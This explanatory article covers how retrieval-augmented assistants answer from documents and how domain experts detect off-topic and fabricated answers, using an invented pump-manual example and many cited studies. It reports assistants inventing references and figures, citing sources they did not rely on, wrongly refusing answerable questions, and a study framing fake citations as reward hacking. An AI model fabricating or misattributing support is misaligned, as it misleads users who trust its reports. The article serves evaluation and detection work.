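# Off-topic and fabricated answers in retrieval-augmented assistants and how domain experts detect them

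## How a retrieval-augmented assistant produces an answer

A retrieval-augmented assistant searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then uses a language model to write an answer from them. The collection, called the corpus, may hold a company's manuals, case law or scientific papers. The technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020).

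A language model's knowledge stops where its training stopped. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of what a model will lack. Further training often can't fix this, the paper notes, because many commercial models do not expose the weights that such training would change. A retrieval-augmented assistant instead searches the documents when a user asks a question. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025), which covers 128 highly cited studies, describes the result as a combination of parametric memory, which the model acquired in training, and non-parametric memory, which it consults on demand.

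Suppose a district-heating utility has loaded the manuals for all its pumps into an assistant. An engineer asks how often the relief valve on the K40 pump must be tested. (A relief valve opens to let liquid escape when the pressure gets too high.) Section 9.2 of the K40 manual requires a test every 12 months, or every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C.

### From documents to passages

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. In OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the default passage is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and shares 400 tokens with the next. Splitting text at fixed lengths is fast and predictable, but Tang and colleagues note that it can cut a text off mid-thought. Overlap between passages reduces this problem. In the K40 manual, a cut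 might separate "every 12 months" from the exception for hot liquid. A passage might also keep the interval but lose the name of the pump, if the name appears only on the title page.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question goes through the same conversion, as Google's *File search* explains, and the system looks for the passages whose lists lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of the question's list *q* and the passage's list *p*:

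similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes, so the score depends only on direction, and two lists that point the same way score 1.

OpenAI illustrates the difference from keyword search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 40% on shared words but only 28% on meaning. A third sentence, which names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, scores 43% on meaning but contains no date. Similarity measures whether a passage covers the same subject as the question, which it can do without answering it. In the pump manual, instructions for *testing* the relief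 valve will be very similar in meaning to a question about how *often* to test it.

Keyword search is good at exactly matching rare strings, such as product codes. An embedding model may represent "K40" and "K60" similarly, while a keyword search can tell them apart. Many systems therefore run both kinds of search. OpenAI describes a file-search tool that does this and then reranks the results, scoring them again for relevance and reordering them before passing any to the model.

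The system often rewrites the user's question before searching. In one of OpenAI's examples, a polite sentence asking for the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". The same tool can split a complex question into several searches. A rewrite can also draw on earlier turns of the conversation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the legal assistant Lexis+ AI receives a follow-up question with the full context of both questions. Suppose the engineer had been asking about the K60 and now types "and the relief valve on the K40?" The system has to build a complete question from the two turns, and it can carry over too much from the first. Tang and colleagues observe that rewriting happens before the system has retrieved any evidence, so an error at this step shows up only as a weaker answer "with no trace of where it was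 lost".

The search returns only the best-scoring passages, by default at most ten in OpenAI's search. In newer "agentic" designs, the model determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. OpenAI's current file-search tool works this way and runs when the model calls it. An assistant with access to a full set of manuals can therefore answer a question without searching them.

### From passages to an answer

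Retrieval-augmented assistants usually paste the retrieved passages into the prompt, next to the question and some instructions. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system of this kind for questions about scientific papers, using an openly available model so that they could inspect every part. The system retrieves individual sentences. It finds the 12 closest to the question, extracts key phrases from them, adds those phrases to the question and searches again, up to a total of 60 sentences. Each sentence is labelled with the title of its paper, its section heading and an identifying number, so that the model can cite it. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from this material and to cite a source for each claim.

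That instruction is just more text in the prompt for the model to process, and nothing in such a pipeline stops the model from writing a sentence that no passage supports. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call perfect adherence an open challenge. Citations also vary in how much they help a reader. Those in OpenAI's sample response identify a file but no page or section, so a reader with a thick pump manual would still have most of the checking to do.

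### What the model brings from its training

The original mathematics shows why the passages never have the model to themselves. Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer roughly as

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the top few passages. The first factor comes from the search. The second comes from the language model, and it depends on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training fixed, as well as on the passage. Pasting passages into a prompt is simpler than this weighted sum, but the dependence is the same: every word comes out of passages and parameters together.

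Lewis and colleagues found evidence that their system drew on the language model's memory as well as on retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans of text would have scored zero in those cases. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of these answers, so the figure does not measure memory alone. A second observation is stronger evidence of memory. When the system wrote about Hemingway, it relied on one particular document to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but relied on it less after the first word. The researchers then gave the language model the words "The Sun" without any retrieved text, and it completed the title.

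They counted this as a strength, which it is for famous novels, but it is a hazard for a K40 pump because the training data may have included hundreds of other pump manuals. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models sometimes kept to what they had learned in training and sometimes followed the retrieved text when the two disagreed.

Models also vary in how they respond when the retrieved passages are related to the question but don't contain the answer, and they don't reliably refrain from answering. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this by pairing wiki pages about the video game Minecraft, as they stood in March 2025, with questions about things added to the game later. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma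 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said the item did not exist, gave its value as 0, and offered the figure for golden horse armour instead. One round of retrieval made models significantly more likely to acknowledge that the answer was missing in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting. Letting them request up to two more rounds made them significantly less likely to do so than a single round did in 30 of the 40.

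The model may already have had the answer and attached a passage that happens to agree with it, so a citation does not establish where a claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations did not reflect actual reliance on the cited document. This may not matter to an engineer who wants to know when to test a valve, provided the source supports the claim, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to work out why the assistant fails.

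### Three tests of an answer

An answer is *responsive* if it addresses the question asked, whether or not it is true. A claim in it is *correct* if it is true, whatever the documents contain. A claim is *grounded* if the cited or retrieved source supports it. Here are five answers the utility's assistant might give. The answers and the pump are invented.

| Answer | Text | Responsive? | Correct? | Grounded? |
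|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Every 12 months, or every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C (K40 manual, section 9.2)." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How-to | "Raise the discharge pressure slowly. The relief valve should open at 10 bar (K40 manual, section 9.3)." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nine-month | "Every 9 months (K40 manual, section 14.3)." The manual has no section 14.3. | Yes | No | No |
| Uncited | "Every 12 months, or every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C." | Yes | Yes | Cites nothing |
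| Wrong-pump | "Every 24 months (K60 manual, section 7.1)." The K60 manual does give that interval, for the K60. | Yes | No | Depends on the definition |

An answer can pass one test and fail the others. The nine-month answer passes only the test of responsiveness. The how-to answer would pass only the test of truth if it had no citation and section 9.3 were not among the retrieved passages. If the pressure were misprinted in section 9.3 and the how-to answer repeated the error, it would pass only the test of grounding.

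An answer can be faithful to its source and still fail the user. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark from Connie Tao, Dipanjan Das and colleagues, gives the example of a request to summarise why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response was that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report fully supports that sentence, but the response gives no reasons for the fall. The benchmark marks such responses ineligible and scores them as inaccurate, because a model could otherwise earn a high score by staying short and vague. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two answers that failed for a different reason. Both were faithful to their source pages, but one page was a joke in a forum thread and the other was satire.

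Studies differ most on the grounding test, as the uncited and wrong-pump answers illustrate. In computer science, Magesh and colleagues explain, an answer is grounded if it keeps to the documents provided, even if they are the wrong ones. The wrong-pump answer passes by that definition because its interval appears in the cited passage. Magesh and colleagues, who study legal research tools, also require the source to be applicable, and call a claim that cites an inapplicable source misgrounded. They would class the uncited answer as ungrounded, which they treat as incomplete rather than false because it makes no untrue assertion about a source. A checker who compared that answer with the retrieved passages would pass it if section 9.2 was among them. Much of the literature calls such failures "hallucination", but studies define the word differently. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey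 on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also apply it to answers that depart from the user's instruction.

### The wrong pump and the domain expert

Anyone with the manual open can catch the nine-month answer by looking for section 14.3. That check doesn't catch the wrong-pump answer, because its citation leads to a real manual from the same maker, which does say to test the relief valve every 24 months. A careful outsider could accept this, since two pumps in one series might well share a valve. The engineer knows that the K60 moves cold water and the K40 moves water at 95 °C, and so recognizes that the assistant has stretched a six-month interval to two years.

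In a real example from law, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI a question about abortion law, and it answered with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real case that had not been overruled, but that case only described *Casey*. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because catching one requires opening the source, understanding it, and judging what authority it still has.

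That judgement falls to a domain expert, a person with professional knowledge of the subject of the questions, as distinct from the developer who built the assistant or an annotator who rates text on any topic. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists question the system about papers the scientists had written. In one example, about the first trial of a microphone array, the assistant's answer gave a place, a year and a count of faulty microphones. A developer who reviewed the answer noted that it lacked detail and crucial information. The expert, who had worked on the array, knew that an earlier test had been the main trial and that most of the lessons for improving the array came from the testing the answer left out.

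## Recognising an answer that has left the question

Before checking any facts, a reviewer has to check whether the assistant answered the question. This check is quicker than opening sources, but it is easy to skip because an off-topic answer usually uses many of the same words as the question. Off-topic answers take several forms, and a check that catches one can miss another.

### Misreading and redirection

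Sometimes an assistant tries to answer the question but misinterprets part of it. The system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built was asked how a paper had reconciled the differences between real-world and simulated data. A correct answer would have explained how the paper normalised the two sets of data for comparison, but the assistant discussed ways to make the simulation more realistic.

Another expert asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The system engages only in a crash. The expert complained that the assistant did not recognise that a crash can't count as nominal operation, and added that seeing this takes background knowledge. A reviewer can catch such an answer by picking out the question's key words, writing down what each means in the field, and checking that the answer uses them in that sense. If the reviewer has defined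 "nominal operation" as "normal running, with no crash", they can see that a benefit that arises only in a crash doesn't belong in the answer. Someone outside the field can follow the same steps but may write down the wrong meaning.

In question redirection, the assistant answers a related question instead of the one asked. One expert asked how diffractive optics (components that steer light by diffraction) are made, and the answer described their properties and applications. "None of it's wrong", the expert said, "but it's not the question that was asked." Another expert asked about the experimental results for an actuator (a device that produces movement) and got an accurate account of its design goals.

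A reviewer can detect redirection by reading the answer with the question covered, writing down the question it best answers, and comparing that with the original. The expert with the actuator did something similar when remarking that the assistant had answered the question of how the actuator was designed. For the how-to answer about the K40 pump, the reviewer would write "How do I test the relief valve?" and then uncover "How often must the relief valve be tested?" Both questions are about testing the same valve, so a reviewer who compares only their subjects will miss the difference. Reading the answer first matters because someone who has just read the question may find an answer to it where there is none.

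A redirected answer can pass a fact-check if its claims are true, because fact-checking never uses the question. The checker splits the answer into claims and compares each with a source. If the optics expert was right that nothing in the answer was wrong, it would get full marks however thorough the check. Eight of the ten experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' second phase noticed misreadings without a checklist, but only one noticed a redirection. Redirection may have been rarer, though it is also harder to see.

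### Padding and the wrong scope

An assistant can answer the question and then add material the user didn't request. When an expert asked for the main technical proposition of a paper, the response went on to its justification and impact, and the expert said, "I didn't ask for that". In such cases, the reviewer strikes out every sentence that isn't needed to answer the question. The struck sentences are padding if an answer remains, but if nothing remains, the assistant has answered a different question.

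Striking out the off-topic parts of an answer takes knowledge of the subject. The engineer's K40 moves water at 95 °C, so the clause "or every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C" applies to it. A developer might delete that clause from the K40 answer because the engineer never mentioned temperature.

The wrong-pump answer has a different fault. It gives a test interval, as the engineer wanted, but for the K60 instead of the K40. An answer can also rely on last year's tax rate, another country's law or another group of patients. The reviewer lists everything the question specifies (product, period, place, group) and looks for each item in the cited passage. Checking the answer alone isn't enough, because the assistant may write "K40" above a figure taken from the K60 manual. If the passage doesn't name the pump, the reviewer has to check the section heading or the title page.

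Evaluations of search do little to discourage this error. They commonly judge a retrieved document mainly on whether it concerns the same subject as the query, according to the RETECO Organizers' *FIRST CALL FOR PARTICIPATION*, for a 2027 research competition. Collections full of near-identical pages add to the problem. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) gathered web pages from several banks and several telecoms companies for *MTRAG-UN*, a benchmark of conversations with retrieval-augmented assistants. The best search method's top five results contained 32% of the relevant passages for questions about the banks, 39% for telecoms and an average of 52% for the other subjects. The researchers think that similar pages from different companies, such as pages on checking accounts, are a likely reason, along with longer documents and denser links between pages. Their figures measure missed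 passages, not wrong-scope answers, but a search that misses one bank's page may well return a similar page from another bank.

### When the documents hold no answer

The engineer will eventually ask something the manuals don't cover, such as how many years the K40's relief valve lasts. The assistant may then draw on the model's training and reply that relief valves typically last ten years. Martin-Boyle and colleagues saw this happen, despite the instructions in their prompt, when experts asked questions the supplied papers didn't cover, and one expert complained of "broad answers".

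An off-topic answer can address a general question instead of the specific one the user asked. To test an answer about the K40 pump, a reviewer can replace "K40" with another pump's name. If the answer reads just as well, nothing in it is specific to the K40. The reviewer then searches the manuals by hand, because a general-sounding sentence may still have a source.

The assistant should have replied that the manuals don't give the valve's lifetime. That reply would address the question, provided it was true. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' system told one expert that a paper did not explicitly state the type of microphone architecture, though the paper's whole purpose was to explain it. It told another that a paper did not provide certain numerical results, which were in a table on page 8. Experts therefore need to search the source by hand to check a refusal, just as they do for a general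 answer.

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the benchmark with the banks, uses this rule in its scoring. A model that declines gets full marks if the documents contain no answer and zero if they do. No model in that study handled unanswerable questions well. Two of the Llama models did comparatively well on them, but only because they declined too often on questions in general. A year later, Rosenthal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often declined when they should.

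A question can also be unclear in scope. Suppose the engineer types "How often must the relief valve be tested?" without naming a pump. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models tend to pick one plausible meaning and answer that. In their benchmark, a good response asks the user to clarify. It also answers each meaning briefly if there are only two or three, or lists the meanings if there are a few more. So if the assistant answers for the K60, the reviewer should note whether it disclosed that it was assuming that pump.

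Some unexpected answers come from a fair reading of the question. In one case, an assistant was asked how a study's qualitative findings complemented or contradicted its quantitative results. It explained how the interviews added context to trends in the survey, but did not go through the points of agreement one by one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues accepted this reading and separately recorded an invented reference in the same answer. A reviewer can test a reading by asking whether a competent colleague, given only the words of the question, could have taken it that way. A second expert should do this, because whoever wrote the question knows what they meant and is badly placed to judge.

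### One cardiology question, asked 600 times

Conversational drift occurs when earlier turns pull the assistant away from the current question. It is harder to recognise than the failures above because the answer can look like any of them. The reviewer can check for it by asking the question again in a new conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users spread a request over several turns, notes that estimating the effect of history on answers requires running each final prompt both with and without that history. The reviewer first has to write out a follow-up such as "and on the K40?" in full, and then run each version several times, because the same assistant can give different answers to the same prompt.

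*RAG in clinical practice* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a single question. The assistant searched one document, the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary syndromes (long-term disease of the arteries that supply the heart), and passed the five closest passages to OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The question came from an imagined patient who had undergone bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery, after a heart attack. The patient asked which drug to take for life to keep blood platelets from clumping, assuming no separate need for an anticoagulant, and how strongly the guideline recommends it. The patient also asked when doctors may consider two such drugs for a time.

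To create a history, the researchers had another model write 50 questions on related topics, which the assistant answered. They then asked the assistant the patient's question 100 times with no history and 100 times each after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 exchanges. GPT-5 labelled an answer a hallucination if the retrieved passages did not support it. With no history, 5 of the 100 answers got that label. After 10 exchanges, 40 did, and with longer histories the number stayed between 37 and 44.

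Jung and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the search, which used the conversation history as well as the question. An embedding represents all the text that goes into it, so ten exchanges on related topics can outweigh one question. With no history, the search found the passage that recommends aspirin for life after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned a passage about a different procedure, stenting, in which a doctor props the artery open from the inside with a small tube. That passage was also about patients who need an anticoagulant, whereas the question was about patients who don't. The researchers worry that a doctor who has already had several good answers from the assistant will not check the next one.

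The rise is too large to attribute to chance, but it was measured on one question, in one system, with one simulated dialogue. All five histories came from that dialogue, so the five high rates hardly count as separate findings. Running one question a hundred times measures how consistently the assistant answers it, not what share of cardiology questions it would get wrong.

The hallucination label causes more trouble, because it can be applied to a correct claim. Jung and colleagues print one answer that passed and one that GPT-5 labelled a hallucination. Both give the same advice on aspirin, but the second also grades two other recommendations: Class IIb, a weak recommendation, for the optional second drug after bypass surgery, and Class I, the strongest, for the usual twelve months on two drugs after a heart attack. GPT-5 applied the label because the retrieved text did not state these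 classes. It did not find that they were wrong, although the paper later describes an "incorrect recommendation class". A class printed elsewhere in the guideline, in a passage that the search had missed, would have received the same label.

Both printed answers are on topic, since they address the two things the patient asked. GPT-5's notes on the second answer also appear to list the aspirin recommendation among the points the retrieved text supported, so the search probably still returned something about bypass surgery. The paper shows one passage about stenting but doesn't count how many runs retrieved it. After ten exchanges, 60 of the 100 answers still passed. The 40% that failed contained something the retrieved text did not support. A cardiologist who marked the same answers on whether they addressed the question and were true might have reached very different numbers.

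### Other tests of long conversations

Larger studies confirm that conversations make retrieval harder. When Katsis and colleagues used the whole conversation as the search query, the search often returned the same passages over and over. With a better query, the top five results still contained only 47% of the relevant passages for later questions, compared with 89% for opening questions.

Jung and colleagues recommend searching with only the user's latest question. Two other studies help to test that advice. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that depend on several facts into clues and revealed the clues one turn at a time. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) placed 801 questions on medicine, finance and law at the end of short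 dialogues and tried different search queries with one small model.

| Study | Measure | Latest question alone | With earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsis and colleagues | Relevant passages found in the top five | 49% | 52% (question rewritten using the history) |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Relevant passages found in the top five | 40% | 49% (question rewritten using the history) |
| Handa and Azad | Points lost compared with asking the full question at once | 7.1 | 5.1 (all the user's turns) |
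| Chen and colleagues | Factual score, searching at every turn | 41.0 | 37.8 (full dialogue) |

How earlier turns affect retrieval depends on what they contain. In Handa and Azad's conversations they held parts of the question, so a search on the last clue alone was bound to miss some of it, whereas in the cardiology dialogue the final question was complete and the earlier ones were separate matters. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide across eight sets of conversations. Retrieval got steadily worse with each turn in two sets where the topic switches, and better in two where the context stays the same. The other four showed little change over the first few turns.

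Rewriting the question so that it stands alone is a compromise, since it brings in only the history that the question needs. Rosenthal and colleagues found that it helped most with questions that made no sense on their own, raising the share of relevant passages found from 39% to 52%. A rewrite can also lose information. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a research competition, reports that the user's last message joined to a rewrite worked better than either alone. So the evidence supports keeping irrelevant history out of the search, but not Jung and colleagues' stricter rule.

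Fixing the search would not remove the whole problem. Handa and Azad compared answers to the full question with answers to the same question given clue by clue, using only cases in which the assistant had retrieved every supporting passage both times. The clue-by-clue answers still scored 11.6 points lower on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), which tested models that also handle images or sound, likewise found that a model can recover the relevant history and still fail to apply it.

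Across all their conversations, Handa and Azad measured an average loss of 11.7% when the search used all the user's turns. A question's good runs fell by only 1.9 points, but the gap between its good and bad runs widened by 47%, so a single rerun in a new conversation could easily miss this kind of problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports that models also do worse without any retrieval, with an average drop of 39% across six kinds of writing and coding task.

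Mistakes in earlier answers seem to do more damage than a long history. Chen and colleagues found that longer histories mainly made answers wordier, while accuracy suffered most from errors in the model's own earlier answers, especially errors related to the final question. On 100 finance questions, the model did better when its earlier answers were replaced with correct ones than when it got the final question with no history. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a more selective experiment, in which the researchers changed one earlier answer at a time and replayed the user's messages. In 63.7% of the failed conversations they selected, at least one such change improved the result, though most changes made no difference. A reviewer who suspects drift should therefore check the assistant's earlier answers for mistakes.

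*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one wrong answer predicts the next. On a set of trivia questions, without retrieval, models answered wrongly 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, so part of that difference may come from subjects the models knew badly. The effect faded when they shuffled the questions, which fits both that explanation and the possibility that one wrong answer leads to another.

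Newer training may shrink these losses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models go wrong because they misread what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained fairly small models to behave in a conversation as they do when they get all the information at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

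## Recognising invented content and checking claims against sources

An answer that addresses the question may still contain things the assistant made up. Invented content is often a specific detail, such as a page number, a percentage or an author's name. These details make an answer look well researched, but a reviewer can also look them up.

### What assistants invent

The system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built often cited real papers with the wrong journal name, author list or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). In one reference it got only one author right. It referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 of a paper with four tables. It also invented performance figures and percentage differences. Two of the ten experts in the second phase noticed made-up equations or mathematical relationships.

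Anyone can catch a false page number by opening the document, but catching invented terms and mechanisms takes expertise. One expert asked whether a shortcut known as the compact assumption would reduce accuracy in "higher frequency BVI noise". In helicopter rotor research, BVI means blade-vortex interaction, in which a blade meets the swirling air left by an earlier blade. The assistant expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem", a mathematical term abbreviated BVP. It then discussed the compact assumption's effect on the monopole term, the noise a blade makes by pushing air aside. BVI noise belongs to the dipole term, which comes from the forces on the blade. The answer was fluent and referred to sections of the paper, but it applied what the paper says about one kind of noise to another. Reviewers should check terms and abbreviations early, because a wrong definition casts doubt on every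 claim that uses the term.

Another expert asked what a diffractive optic is. The assistant replied that it works through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and left out diffraction, which gives the device its name. Looking up the four processes would not have exposed the error, because they are all real, so the expert had to know that the device relies on diffraction.

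An assistant can also attach a real source to something that doesn't exist. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but unpublished 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. Judge Brinkema wrote it, and it has been cited only once outside the case's own history. TheTOOL may have found the case because its name includes the fictional judge's first name. A reviewer who checked only that the case exists would have accepted the answer.

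### Garbled and fabricated references

Errors in references range from a misspelt surname to an imaginary paper, so reviewers need a rule for telling a slip from a fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the details still identify one real work. A garbled surname with the right title, year and venue is a slip. So is a DOI that leads nowhere, provided the other details identify one paper. A reference is a fabrication if its DOI or author list belongs to a different paper. If there is no positive evidence either way, the reference is labelled "unverifiable".

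Failing to find a reference is weak evidence that it was fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared references it could not verify with the titles of real publications. It classed 58.3% as probably real papers that had narrowly missed its threshold for a match, and only 6.0% resembled nothing in the database. By contrast, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as entirely invented. The results probably differ because the first study started with failed searches and the second with known fabrications.

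Software that extracts references can also create false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a 17% rate of phantom references in survey papers about AI. When the researchers checked the source files of 50 surveys, they found a rate of about 0.14%. The 17% figure came from the way they had extracted and classified the citations.

These three studies concern academic writing. A retrieval-augmented assistant should do better because it can take its references from the corpus. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant can't invent a web address if it cites only documents retrieved from a known collection. Commercial systems may write addresses from memory instead, and the paper found that 3% to 13% of the addresses were fabricated even when models could search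 the web.

### How studies classify unsupported content

An influential early scheme came from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*. Their annotators marked errors in nearly 18,000 responses from six models, which had answered everyday questions, summarised news and described businesses from supplied text. The scheme separates conflict with the source from "baseless" information that the source doesn't contain, and divides each into evident and subtle cases:

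- Evident conflict: the source said that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, and the model wrote 20 to 32 weeks.
- Subtle conflict: the source described a ban on "disparaging" trademarks, and the model wrote "disqualified".
- Evident baseless information: the source said that a couple had divorced in 1968, and the model added that they later reconciled.
- Subtle baseless information: a recipe said to stir in onions, and the model wrote "cooked onions".

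The line between evident and subtle is blurry. One of the paper's subtle examples gives a bar's happy hour as "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", though the source mentioned a happy hour without times. The invented times seem no less evident than an invented reconciliation. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation that found errors in 676 responses the original annotators had passed as clean.

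Baseless information was much more common than contradictions of the source, especially in answers to questions, so a reviewer who looks only for contradictions will miss most of the invented content.

Niu and colleagues compared responses only with the supplied text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, expanded the classification to eleven categories, which also cover factual accuracy, following the instruction and consistency within the answer. They merged the two baseless types into one and added two kinds of invention about the world. A "fabricated entity" is something that doesn't exist, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater crystal network that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise. A "fictional attribution" is an invented claim about a real person or thing, such as that Tsar Nicholas II held secret talks with the British government about a new monarchy.

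In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme for conversational financial assistants. Its first criterion is whether the dialogue and retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question, so it also covers wrongful refusals.

| What the answer does | Niu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the source | Evident conflict; subtle conflict | Contradiction with input content | Contradictory (also covers conflict with earlier turns) |
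| Adds what the source lacks | Evident or subtle baseless information | Baseless information | Unverifiable |
| Answers when the passages hold no answer | – | – | False acceptance |
| Refuses when the passages hold the answer | – | – | False refusal |
| Departs from the question or instruction | – | Task type inconsistency; task requirement inconsistency | Irrelevance |
| Omits needed information | – | Information omission | – |
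| Contradicts itself or is disjointed | – | Contradiction within output content; structural incoherence | – |
| Gets facts about the world wrong | – | Factual recall error; factual inference error | – |
| Invents facts about the world | – | Fabricated entity; fictional attribution | – |

One claim can belong in several rows. If an assistant working from the pump manuals invented a part, that part would be both baseless and a fabricated entity. Xu and colleagues avoided such overlaps by planting a single error in each example, but they acknowledge that real answers often contain several errors of different types. Reviewers keep more information if they record separately whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

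### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the engineer tells the assistant that the K40 pump is moving water at 95 °C, and asks what to know before testing its relief valve. The assistant gives this answer, which is invented, like the manuals:

> "Test the valve every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C (K40 manual, section 9.2). It should open at 12 bar (K40 manual, section 9.3). Let the pump cool for 10 minutes first (K60 manual, section 7.2). If the valve sticks, replace it instead of cleaning it (K40 manual, section 9.3)."

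**Step 1: Split the answer into single claims.** A source should be able to confirm or refute each claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives "Tesla is very successful" as an example of a statement too vague to check. It also requires each claim to keep any causal or conditional relationship in the original sentence, so "Test the valve every 6 months" has to keep its temperature condition. Claims also have to make sense on their own, so the reviewer adds missing context, as *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) does with sentences from Wikipedia. For example, "It should open at 12 bar" becomes "The K40's relief valve should open at 12 bar".

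**The second step is to find the cited passage.** The reviewer should open the document itself, even if the assistant displays a quotation, because the quotation may be invented too. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions with quotations from retrieved articles. The share of valid quotations ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. If a dead link or a paywall blocks the source, the reviewer should record that instead of calling the claim unsupported. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has a separate "error" label for such cases.

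**Step 3: Decide whether the passage supports, contradicts or does not address the claim.** The reviewer ignores whether the claim is true at this point, as Kartáč and colleagues instructed their veterinary experts to do. Section 9.2 supports the test interval. Section 9.3 says the valve should open at 10 bar, so it contradicts the claimed pressure. Section 7.2 of the K60 manual supports the cooling time. Section 9.3 explains how to test the valve but doesn't mention a sticking valve, so it doesn't address the advice to replace it.

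Some claims overstate their source only slightly. *Peerify* (2026) uses a "partially supported" label for cases such as a claim that a method beats all its rivals when the paper shows it beats most of them. Even trained people find these judgements hard. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, but two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so a second reviewer is worth having.

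**Step 4: Check that the source exists and applies.** Finding the passage in step 2 proves that the manual exists, but the reviewer has to look elsewhere for any outside standard or paper cited in the answer. The reviewer then checks that the source's scope covers the question. The cooling time fails this check because it comes from the K60 manual.

**Step 5** is to check whether the claim is true, using evidence other than the cited passage. The metal plate on the valve gives its opening pressure as 10 bar, so 12 bar is wrong. Section 9.1 of the K40 manual requires an hour of cooling, and the engineer knows that a pump full of water at 95 °C won't be safe to open after ten minutes. A service bulletin from the maker, which nobody loaded into the assistant, confirms the test interval and calls for replacing a valve that sticks.

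| Claim | Cited passage | Source applies? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 6 months above 80 °C | Supports it | Yes | Yes |
| Valve opens at 12 bar | Contradicts it | Yes | No |
| Cool for 10 minutes | Supports it | No | No |
| Replace a sticking valve | Does not address it | Yes | Yes |

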